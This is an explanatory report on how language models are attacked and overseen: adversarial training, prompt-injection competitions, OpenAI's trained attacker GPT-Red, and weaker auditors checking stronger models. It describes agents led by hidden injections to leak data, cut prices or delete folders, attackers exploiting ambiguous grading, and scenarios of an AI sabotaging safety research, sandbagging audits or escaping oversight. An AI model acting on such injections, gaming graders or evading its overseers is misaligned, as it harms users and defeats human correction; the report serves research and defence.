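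The main attack, GCG, is an algorithm with no general language skill, so in that respect it is as weak as an attacker can be. But it has white-box access, meaning full access to the target model's internals, and uses this to choose which tokens to change.

Before adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was to pick the longer of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models were consistently better at resisting harmful requests, but their developers had already given them safety training.

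The researchers then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 attacked texts to a growing collection, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. They also made the attack stronger as training went on. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and more training brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary texts stayed about the same or improved.

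Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to become equally robust, but used more computation in total because each round required more. Those that were more robust at the start kept their advantage, but it did not grow. So larger models learned from fewer examples, but the training did not help them disproportionately.

To compare the two sides, the researchers calculated how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. If D is the computation the defender has spent on adversarial training and A is what the attacker needs for one text, the relationship is roughly

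A = c × D^s,

where c and s depend on the model. The exponent s was below 1 for every model size, so doubling D multiplies A by 2^s, which is less than 2. If s were 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only 41% more computation to cancel out a doubling by the defender. If both sides double their spending, the attacker gains.

This describes how fast each side's use of resources grows, not which side needs more. The defender spends D once to protect every user, while the attacker spends A on each text. An attacker who needs one success is much better off than one who needs thousands, unless the same attack works repeatedly.

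The larger models were also harder to attack for a given share of their original training computation. If this trend continues, attacks on very large, adversarially trained models could eventually require more computation than the defence. But that is a long extrapolation, because the models compared had at most about 7 billion parameters and did simple classification tasks.

The models had learned to resist strings added at the end of a text, but this defence worked less well when the attacker moved the string. When the attacker put it nine-tenths of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones kept less. When it came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted it. KataGo's attackers got around its training in a similar way, by using rings of a different shape.

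### Thinking longer as a defence

A reasoning model can examine an attack when it arrives, whereas adversarial training has to be finished beforehand. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) reported that giving OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason made them more robust to a variety of attacks. In many cases the attacks' success rate approached zero, although there were important exceptions. The researchers had not trained the models against attacks on these tasks.

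Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, later found that more reasoning made smaller open models more robust too. But when the intermediate reasoning steps were exposed, it consistently made them less robust. A developer who shows users the model's reasoning may therefore lose the protection.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and that even light training on attacked data can increase the benefit. This may partly explain why more reasoning time barely helped o3-mini, which was among the easier models to attack in the competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*.

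Evidence from human attackers is mixed on whether thinking makes a model harder to attack. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, people attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash in five scenarios without added defences. They succeeded more often when the model's thinking was switched on in three scenarios, and less often in the other two. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their own competition, 35% worked on Kimi K2 without thinking and 30% with it.

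Letting a model reason for longer doesn't guarantee that it will withstand an adaptive attacker either. An attacker with unlimited queries to the model can see which attacks still work despite the extra reasoning and improve on those.

### How well do people still do?

Panfilov and colleagues assume in their forecast that human attackers' ability stays fixed while models improve. Two public competitions in 2025 show how well people did against that year's models.

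| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |

In the first competition, which ran for a month in the spring, participants made every model break every rule the organisers had chosen. Anthropic's Claude models were the most resistant. Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

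The second competition used only hidden injections, and in most scenarios the agent's final reply also had to conceal what had happened. People succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts and at least once in each of the 37 scenarios. They succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts and in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

Nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the scenarios, whereas every model in the first competition was broken in every scenario. But the concealment rule made success harder, and there were far fewer attempts per model, about 21,000 on average compared with about 82,000 in the first competition. The difference therefore may not mean that models were becoming too strong for human attackers. Attackers also showed no sign of running out of ideas, since successes against every model kept growing roughly in proportion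 to the number of attempts.

These rates don't measure how often attacks would succeed in everyday use. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, advantages a real attacker often lacks. A few skilled participants also strongly influenced the results, so the average participant would probably have done worse.

Breaking the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, took better attacks. Attacks that worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, while attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, had a 0% success rate on Opus. A tester who collects attacks on weak models may therefore learn nothing about a strong one.

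Dziemian and colleagues also ran the collected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody had adapted an attack to Gemini 3 Pro, so the difference may overstate the improvement. Gemini 2.5 had looked similarly safe when Shi and colleagues tried old injections on it, before they built new ones.

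People have since lost their lead over automated attackers. In 2026, Wallace and colleagues used scenarios from the same competition to compare models with the human participants. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it on the target, and did better when it could query the target. GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, succeeded in far more scenarios than either the people or GPT-5.5.

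## What happens when attacker and defender are trained against each other?

GPT-Red learned to attack by practising against models that were learning to resist it. Most attackers described so far had practised on a frozen target, and most defences relied on attacks collected beforehand. When both sides keep learning, the attacker has to find a new approach each time the defender blocks the old one, and the defender gets a steady supply of attacks that still work. The nine rounds of attack and repair with KataGo followed the same process more slowly.

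### Earlier games between two language models

Researchers have trained attacker and defender language models against each other since 2023. In MART, Ge and colleagues alternated between training the attacker and the defender for several rounds. The attacker learned from prompts that had worked, and the defender learned from safe answers to them. The same year, Ma and colleagues treated the process as a game with many players, to develop a varied group of attackers instead of a single one.

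*Learning to Attack and Defend* describes two methods from 2025 that train attacker and defender against each other. In Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam, one model plays both roles in a zero-sum game and learns from both. Paulus and colleagues' AdvGame uses two separate models, which learn from comparisons between better and worse outcomes. Paulus and colleagues had found training unstable with GRPO, the method used to train the small specialist attackers.

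*Learning to Attack and Defend*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, did get GRPO to work with two models. The researchers first trained the attacker alone, because otherwise the defender would have dominated. They then alternated between the two, freezing one while training the other. A judge scored each of the defender's replies from 0 to 1 for how far it fulfilled the harmful request, and the defender's reward was 1 minus that score.

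A defender trained only on this reward could get a perfect score by refusing every request, so the researchers added harmless requests and rewarded helpful answers to them. To stop the defender from confusing the judge by switching languages, they also gave it no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request came from a non-Latin alphabet. The attacker tended to answer the harmful request itself instead of getting the defender to answer it.

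The resulting defenders were about as safe as those from rival methods and kept their general abilities. But the attacks became less varied during training, and two published remedies didn't help. The researchers warn that a defender trained this way may be less robust to unfamiliar attacks.

These games provide little evidence about weaker attackers. Self-RedTeam's attacker and defender are the same model, and the Microsoft team trained attackers with 7 and 14 billion parameters against a 7-billion-parameter defender from the same model family.

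### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI's version is far larger. Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, and gave it about as much reinforcement learning as recent GPT-5 models received in total. To get enough material, they adapted tasks OpenAI already used to train its models, such as searching the web, handling email and writing code, so that the attacker can change something the defender is about to read.

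One round of training works like this:

1. The training program chooses a task, a set of files and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the result of a tool call, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender delete a folder or leak simulated private data. GPT-Red also sees a little of the context, typically the user's latest message.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it. These trials earn no reward.
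4. GPT-Red submits a final version. Automatic checks give it zero reward if the attack breaks the rules.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
6. Graders check whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

For hidden injections, GPT-Red is rewarded for achieving the goal, and the defender is rewarded for ignoring the injection and finishing the task. If the defender stops work as soon as it suspects an attack, neither side earns a reward, so this game is not zero-sum. Direct injections, in which a user tries to override a developer's instructions, are often closer to zero-sum. A program checks whether the defender broke an instruction and rewards the side that succeeded.

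For jailbreaks, a judge rates how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red is trained to raise this rating, and the defender is trained to lower it.

### Keeping the attacker honest

An attacker that can change anything the defender sees will soon learn to change parts that no real attacker could reach. Wallace and colleagues therefore let GPT-Red edit only one tool response or a few unimportant files. Some tasks also limit the attack's length or require it to match the format of the text it replaces. Ordinary programs and language models together check that attacks follow these rules.

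Jailbreaks must pass two more checks. One rejects any attack that already contains the harmful material and asks only for something superficial, such as a translation, because the user would learn nothing new. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

Attackers still found gaps in the grading. In one direct-injection task, the defender's instructions banned special symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading program counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploited such ambiguous cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, describes a later version of these tasks with clearer grading.

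### Why one defender was not enough

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues then added more defenders that were good at resisting different attacks. Since no single attack beat them all, the attacker had to probe each defender for its own weakness.

One study trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. Many of these attacks failed against the other defenders, which showed that the attacker had learned to treat its opponents differently. DeepMind had earlier done the reverse with AlphaStar, training its main agents against a variety of attackers, which made the agents harder to beat.

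The defenders' continued learning also mattered. In a smaller experiment, the attacker's success rate repeatedly dipped as the defender blocked one approach, then recovered as the attacker found another. The attacker found simple attacks first and more elaborate ones only late in training. Later attackers beat nearly every version of the defender more often than earlier attackers did. KataGo's later attackers also beat its older defenders.

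Attackers trained against an unchanging defender did well against that defender but worse against others, and they were more likely to repeat the same attacks. But the small Llama attacker that Guo and colleagues trained against one frozen model also broke a dozen others.

The defender also benefited from training against an attacker that learned. Wallace and colleagues compared defenders trained against a prompted attacker, a prompted attacker that could test its attacks first, and an attacker that learned throughout training. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and was the most robust to direct injections that it hadn't trained on.

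### GPT-Red against people and older models

The best-known result comes from testing GPT-Red on scenarios from the 2025 competition organised by Dziemian and colleagues. GPT-Red had not trained on any of these scenarios, and it wrote new attacks against GPT-5.1 to replace the human-written ones. OpenAI reported in its announcement that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

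GPT-Red also attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini, trying to make it leak data in ten situations. For comparison, GPT-5.5 attempted the same task with the same tools and instructions. The two progressed at a similar rate on the easy situations, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding injections that worked. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, so this is unusually direct evidence of what specialised training adds.

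A third test targeted an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a closely matched simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

None of these targets was more capable than the attacker. GPT-5.1 was several releases older than the model GPT-Red started from, and GPT-5.4 mini was a small model from an earlier release. Wallace and colleagues also point out that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries, so the results don't show that it is better than people at everything.

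### How well did GPT-5.6 resist?

Once GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for the training of GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had already contributed to previous models, from GPT-5.2 onwards according to the paper and from GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. Wallace and colleagues then tested GPT-5.6 in several ways:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- |
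| GPT-Red writes new hidden injections and can try them on the target | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human-written injections from the 2025 competition | None succeeded |
| Injections that imitate the target's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole domain withheld from training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |

OpenAI also found no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals, so GPT-5.6 didn't become safer by doing less.

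The last row is lower partly because the researchers made the test hard. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from every domain and everything involving coding agents. GPT-5.6 improved on all of this held-out material, which is good evidence that it learned more than a list of known attacks. But it still failed nearly half the time in the hardest of these tests.

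The figure of under 4% is a share of attempts, so an attacker that kept trying would succeed in a larger share of scenarios.

GPT-Red could revise its attacks against GPT-5.6, but its weights were fixed by then. KataGo's retrained defenders also beat the latest attacker, but then lost to the next one. The equivalent test would be to resume training GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6, but Wallace and colleagues don't report doing this.

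### The same model against other people's attacks

An attack that GPT-Red never tries is missing from GPT-5.6's training and from any test that relies on GPT-Red. Withholding some of GPT-Red's attacks from training and testing on them helps only partly, because they come from the same attacker. GPT-Red also worked within limits that a real attacker might not respect, such as changing only one tool response. It was trained less on images, long conversations and jailbreaks than on ordinary text injections.

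GPT-5.6's results were different against other people's attacks. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reported results on 1,130 injections from a newer competition run by Gray Swan, the security company that also ran the 2025 one. People wrote these attacks for 28 new scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use, and the organisers kept attacks that worked on many models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-Red against each of the three GPT-5.6 models, of which Sol is the most capable and Luna the fastest and cheapest.

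| Target | GPT-Red's hidden injections, per attempt | Gray Swan's injections, within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The two columns use different units, but the models can still be ranked within each. Luna looks slightly safer than Sol against GPT-Red, OpenAI's own attacker, but is more than twice as likely as Sol to fail against Gray Swan's attacks. A customer who chose between them based on the GPT-Red results would have picked the more vulnerable model.

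GPT-5.6 Sol was also hardly better than GPT-5.5 at resisting Gray Swan's attacks, despite its training with GPT-Red. This comparison comes from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, so there is reason to examine it carefully. But OpenAI later reported an even higher attack success rate against Sol, 27.0% within 15 attempts, on a larger collection of attacks from the same source.

This doesn't mean that the training failed, since GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition. That competition used only function calls, while the newer attacks cover more kinds of task. But even when a very strong attacker rarely succeeds, others can still have a substantial success rate.

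### More capable, or better trained?

GPT-Red was as capable as GPT-5.5, at least when its training began, and it broke that model but mostly failed against GPT-5.6, which was one generation ahead. This looks like the pattern that Panfilov and colleagues found, in which attackers lose their effectiveness once the target becomes more capable than they are. But GPT-5.6 was also trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so either that training or its greater capability could explain the result. Separating these effects would require a version of GPT-5.6 that had not been trained on those attacks, or a version of GPT-5.5 that had.

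The available evidence suggests that Sol's resistance to GPT-Red comes more from its training than from its capability. Terra and Luna are less capable than Sol but resisted GPT-Red at least as well, presumably because they had also trained on its attacks. The differences are small, though, and a weaker model may sometimes appear resistant because it fails to carry out a harmful action it has agreed to.

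According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did about the same as GPT-5.5 against jailbreak attackers that adapt over several messages. If greater capability protected a model in general, Sol should have improved here too. GPT-Red had practised these attacks much less, so Sol's improvement seems to have been mainly against the kinds of attack GPT-Red had practised more. OpenAI was still revising this test and treats its results as a rough guide.

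Capability may matter more for attacks that a model hasn't trained on. Among the three GPT-5.6 models, the more capable ones resisted Gray Swan's injections better, with Sol well ahead of Luna. But Sol did almost no better than GPT-5.5 on the same attacks despite being more capable, so the relationship is unreliable even within one company's models.

GPT-Red is a poor test of whether a weak attacker can break a strong target, because it started out equal to the best available target, trained on a very large scale and often had access to the probability the target assigned to each word of its reply. But it does show that an attacker can still be useful after its targets have overtaken it. GPT-Red's attacks on older models were used to train a more capable one, which then resisted them. The attacker only had to be strong enough to break the models available while it was training.

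### Later models

OpenAI continued this approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that resistance to hidden injections on the same test with GPT-Red rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-Red's success rate therefore fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

This time outside attacks also became less successful. On 1,810 injections from Gray Swan, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. This is only about a threefold improvement, and some of it may be due to additional safeguards that were switched on in the tested version of Astra.

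OpenAI tested jailbreaks more strictly than before. Half of the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacker that had contributed nothing to Astra's training. The attackers that adapted over several messages were also new to Astra and quite different from the ones it had trained with. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests. Withholding a whole attacker is a better check than withholding some of its attacks, because the defender can't have learned that attacker's patterns. But these attackers also came from OpenAI, so they may miss the same kinds of attack as the ones used in training.

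Anthropic reports that Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company. Astra's 8.5% isn't comparable with these figures because OpenAI used a larger set of attacks, on which Sol also did worse.

Anthropic also used attackers that refine their approach. For coding tasks it used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines search, reinforcement learning and human advice, with 200 attempts at each scenario. For web browsing it used attacks from professional testers, with ten attempts at each. These are the results for models with thinking switched on and no added safeguards:

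| Model | Coding, attempts | Coding, scenarios | Browsing, attempts | Browsing, scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |

In coding, about one attempt in 180 worked against Opus 5, yet Shade broke it in almost a third of the scenarios. Mythos 5 was slightly more robust than Opus 5 in coding, but it failed in more than half of the browsing scenarios, while Opus 5 failed in fewer than a tenth. So even within one company, a model's result against one attacker on one kind of task was a poor guide to its result on another.

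Shade had practised the coding scenarios on earlier models before it attacked the new ones. Its low success rates in coding may therefore be partly due to preparing for different targets, as when Google DeepMind tried old injections on Gemini 2.5. In a separate test of computer use, Shade trained directly on the test cases but still succeeded against Opus 5 in only one of 14 scenarios, compared with seven for Opus 4.8.

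The strongest protection in Anthropic's tests came from combining the model with two safeguards. One scans incoming material for injections, and the other blocks dangerous actions before they happen. With both in place, no browsing attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, although Mythos 5 had often failed without them. The testers had only ten attempts at each scenario, so more persistent attackers might still get through.

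In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) concluded from Anthropic's comparison that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader objected that the paper Schneier had linked to as proof was about jailbreaks. The reader agreed that current language models may always make some errors about which text to trust, but thought that a different design might avoid the problem.

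## Can overseers of superhuman systems count on weaker attackers?

GPT-Red started as a copy of OpenAI's best model. People who oversee a superhuman system may have no equally strong attacker, or none they trust, and would then have to rely on a weaker one. But they would control the target, unlike most of the attackers described so far. Developers usually call a search for failures under these conditions an audit, and the searching model an auditor.

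### Why the advantage might last

An overseer can freeze the target, copy it, reset it and question it millions of times, and the target can't do any of this to the overseer. For example, in Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, the auditor writes the target's standing instructions, invents tools for it to use, makes up the results those tools return, and rolls the conversation back to try a different message.

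Anthropic runs an audit of this kind on its own models. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary by an outside writer, each model goes through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. The auditor can write the beginning of the target's reply and let the target continue it.

An overseer can partly make up for a lack of skill by running many tests. Suppose a target mishandles one situation in 100,000. Someone who tries 100 situations has a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. An overseer who tries a million should see about ten failures, and has less than one chance in 20,000 of seeing none. The target has to handle every test correctly, while the overseer may need only one serious failure to justify delaying a release. Making the target safe is much harder, because the overseer has to find every serious failure.

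The best evidence that weaknesses will persist comes from FAR AI, where Tseng and colleagues tested three defences for Go systems and all three failed. They concluded that developers can't expect superhuman average performance and simple defences to be enough to make other AI systems robust. Their attackers needed to run the target's network and practise against a frozen copy. Outsiders can do this only with models that anyone can download, but an overseer can do it with any model it controls.

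FAR AI co-founder Adam Gleave has since turned to commercial language models. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he discusses FAR AI's head-to-head tests of leading developers' safeguards against misuse. The results were mixed, as one would expect if robustness depended on each developer's effort as well as its models' capabilities.

In *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren't a Thing*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel says the US government had told Anthropic that it could reopen access to its Fable model if it made the model impossible to jailbreak. Goertzel thinks a developer can reduce the risk of jailbreaks and keep it low while people attack the model, but can't eliminate it. He may well be right, but a weaker attacker can only exploit a failure that it is able to find.

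### Why it might fade

Panfilov and colleagues give the main argument against counting on weaker attackers. In their tests, attackers lost most of their success once the target was more capable than the attacker, and the researchers expect the same to happen to human testers. They point out that safety mechanisms are getting stronger, and that more capable models are better at following safety guidelines and working out what a user intends. They expect developers to depend increasingly on automated attackers as manual testing gets harder.

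Panfilov and colleagues also acknowledge two ways their trend could fail. First, people carry what they learn from one attack to the next, which the attackers in the experiment could not do. Second, if training can turn a weak model into a much stronger attacker, its exam score will no longer predict its success. They thought this problem was limited because trained attackers often did poorly against newer targets. The small Llama attacker that broke a dozen other models is a strong counterexample, though all of its targets date from 2025 or earlier.

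How large a gap an attacker can overcome also depends on its method. When Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each attack, the stronger attacks kept working against targets that were further ahead. TAP, the tree search, did best overall. A better procedure could therefore keep a weak attacker effective for longer as targets improve. But the stronger attacks also had steeper curves, so their success fell faster once the gap became too large.

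The GPT-Red team takes a third position, in which attackers remain useful because they improve along with their targets. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved", but they don't plan to rely on weak attackers. They expect each more robust GPT model to give the next attacker better practice, and that attacker's attacks to make the following model more robust.

Building the attacker from the strongest model works for a developer whose main worry is outside attackers. It is less reassuring to an overseer who suspects that the strongest model itself has harmful aims, because the attacker might have them too. It could search badly on purpose or leave out what it found. A weaker model that people have studied for longer may be easier to trust, which is one reason to care whether weaker attackers still work.

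In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine a future in which both sides are partly right. In mid-2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain, which has built a series of increasingly capable models, releases one that is "extremely robust to jailbreaks", so terrorists can get little use out of it while it runs on the company's servers. Panfilov and colleagues cite the scenario as predicting systems that are impossible to jailbreak, which is somewhat stronger than its wording.

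Later in the scenario, OpenBrain uses a model called Agent-3 to watch the more capable Agent-4. Agent-3 struggles, partly because Agent-4 can make itself look good to Agent-3. But when Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, some of the copies get better at safety research, as if Agent-4 had been devoting part of its ability to sabotaging the work. Tools for reading Agent-4's internal activity also raise alarms, and the researchers begin to suspect it.

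In this scenario, Agent-3 exposes the sabotage because it can copy and alter the stronger Agent-4, which no outside attacker could do, and not because it outwits it. A weaker monitor also takes less computing power to run. If it needs a tenth as much as the target, an overseer that uses 1% of its computing power for monitoring can check about a tenth of what the target does. But the scenario is fictional, and Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote it, think it very plausible that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4.

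### How often does a weaker overseer win?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to quantify this by having language models play four games in which a Guard tries to stop or expose a Houdini, the player trying to escape oversight. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. A 400-point lead predicts that people will prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 91% of the time.

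| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that Houdini put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks because a judge who guesses will be right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games.

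Engels and colleagues calculated these percentages from fitted lines, not simple counts of games. They gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, and the lines relate these ratings to general ability. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped the Guards more than the Houdinis. In Debate and Wargames, the Houdinis' ratings hardly rose at all, so more capable models were not noticeably better at escaping oversight.

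Backdoor Code showed the opposite pattern, but mainly because stronger models were better at writing faults that worked. Once a model had written a working fault, its general ability made no difference to whether the Guard noticed. Even the strongest Houdinis barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. This is hard to reconcile with the Guard's estimated 10% success rate, which comes from the fitted lines rather than the matches.

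The estimates already assume that the overseer can divide the problem into stages. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks one that is slightly stronger, which then becomes the trusted model for the next stage. Every stage must work, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

The calculation is simplest when one point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. Let a be the overseer's advantage when both sides have equal general ability, g the total gap and n the number of stages. Each stage then succeeds with probability

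p = 1/(1 + 10^(−(a − g/n)/400)),

and the whole process succeeds with probability p^n. For a gap of 800 points, this gives:

| Stages | Overseer has a 600-point advantage | Overseer has no advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24% | 1% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 65% | 0.03% |

Dividing the gap between the overseer and the system into stages helps a lot if the game favours the overseer, but makes things worse if it doesn't. Even when the game favours the overseer, adding stages eventually reduces the chance of success because there are more places to fail. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend looking for forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and in which greater general ability helps the overseer more than the system it watches.

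Overseers might be able to count on weaker attackers when auditing a frozen copy of a system. The Go attackers succeeded by practising against one particular opponent and rewinding matches they had lost. The Guards in these experiments were ordinary models following instructions, and they could do neither. The games are therefore closer to monitoring a system in use than to searching it for faults before release, and the Guards' low success rates may understate how well weaker attackers would do in such a search. But the Houdinis were only playing a part, and a system trained to escape oversight might do better.

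### What have weaker auditors found?

Few experiments deliberately have a weaker model audit a stronger one. *DeepFact* (2026) did so for fact-checking. Each agent first checked a set of claims alone, then reviewed another agent's verdicts alongside its own. In every pairing, the verdicts after review were more accurate than the reviewed agent's original verdicts, and a weaker agent reviewing a stronger one did about as well as a stronger agent reviewing a weaker one.

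According to the researchers, accuracy depended on the evidence the two agents had already found, so the reviewer's skill at weighing it mattered little. But finding new evidence required stronger agents. A weaker auditor may therefore be good at resolving disagreements about known facts but much worse at discovering a problem nobody has pointed out.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) studied the discovery of failures by varying the sizes of both the auditor and the target. The same safe targets received lower safety scores from stronger auditors, which suggests that weaker auditors had missed problems. But with the strongest auditor, their scores were so close that it was hard to tell which target was safer. A weaker auditor may therefore be more useful for ranking models, even though it gives a worse estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

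More capable models also tended to be better auditors in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026). Across nine models, general capability correlated at 0.59 with how well a model distinguished sabotaged from honest research, which accounts for about a third of the variation. The models came from overlapping families and covered a narrow range of ability, so the result doesn't establish that capability alone made the difference. Some models were fairly good at identifying how the sabotage worked but still rated honest and sabotaged research as similarly suspicious.

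Developers face the problem whenever they audit a new flagship model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as the company's most capable model to date. The auditor of such a model must be a weaker model or a copy of the target, unless another company's model is strong enough.

Audits still find faults in newer models. In Anthropic's automated audit, Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, though better than Mythos 5. It was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to believe unproven claims of authorisation. A reader doesn't need superhuman insight to notice either fault once it appears in a transcript.

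Human attention can still limit how much an audit achieves. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that investigates a model broadly and produces many possibly worrying transcripts. The agent saves people the work of searching, but they still have to read the transcripts and decide which findings are real.

### Who recognises the failure?

In Go, the final score shows whether an attack worked. Without it, KataGo's weakness might have been very hard to see. If an overseer had used another strong program to assess a ring position, that program would probably have rated KataGo as winning, because other strong programs misjudge rings too. Even a beginner could see from the capture that these assessments were wrong.

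A language model's mistakes rarely lead to anything as clear as a capture, so the overseer needs a judge to identify them. The judges in the jailbreak experiments made many errors, but people could usually check their decisions. With a superhuman target, people may not be able to tell a mistake from a correct answer they don't understand.

One substitute is agreement among several models. *Differences That Matter* (2025) describes an auditor, built from a small 4-billion-parameter model, that creates pictures and questions to expose a target's mistakes. A case counts as a failure when several other models agree on an answer and the target gives a different one. Of 1,000 such cases, 81.3% were real failures.

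This method assumes that the target is rarely right when all the others are wrong. Suppose that, on 1,000 questions, the target makes 50 mistakes and the group makes 10, never on the same question. They disagree 60 times, and the target is wrong in 83% of those cases. If the target improves and makes only 10 mistakes while an older group makes 50, they still disagree 60 times, but the target is wrong in only 17% of those cases, so the overseer would spend most of its time investigating correct answers.

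### Shared blind spots

The example also assumed that the target and the group never make the same mistake. When they do, they agree, and the method doesn't detect the mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often this happens.

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so plain agreement is a poor measure of similarity. Goel and colleagues start from a measure that corrects for this:

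k = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. Suppose they actually agree on 91%. Then k = (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Both are wrong on 5.5% of questions, so each model shares 55% of its mistakes with the other, compared with 10% under independence. A judge that relied on its own answers would therefore miss more than half of the other model's mistakes, despite being right 90% of the time.

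Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every possible answer.

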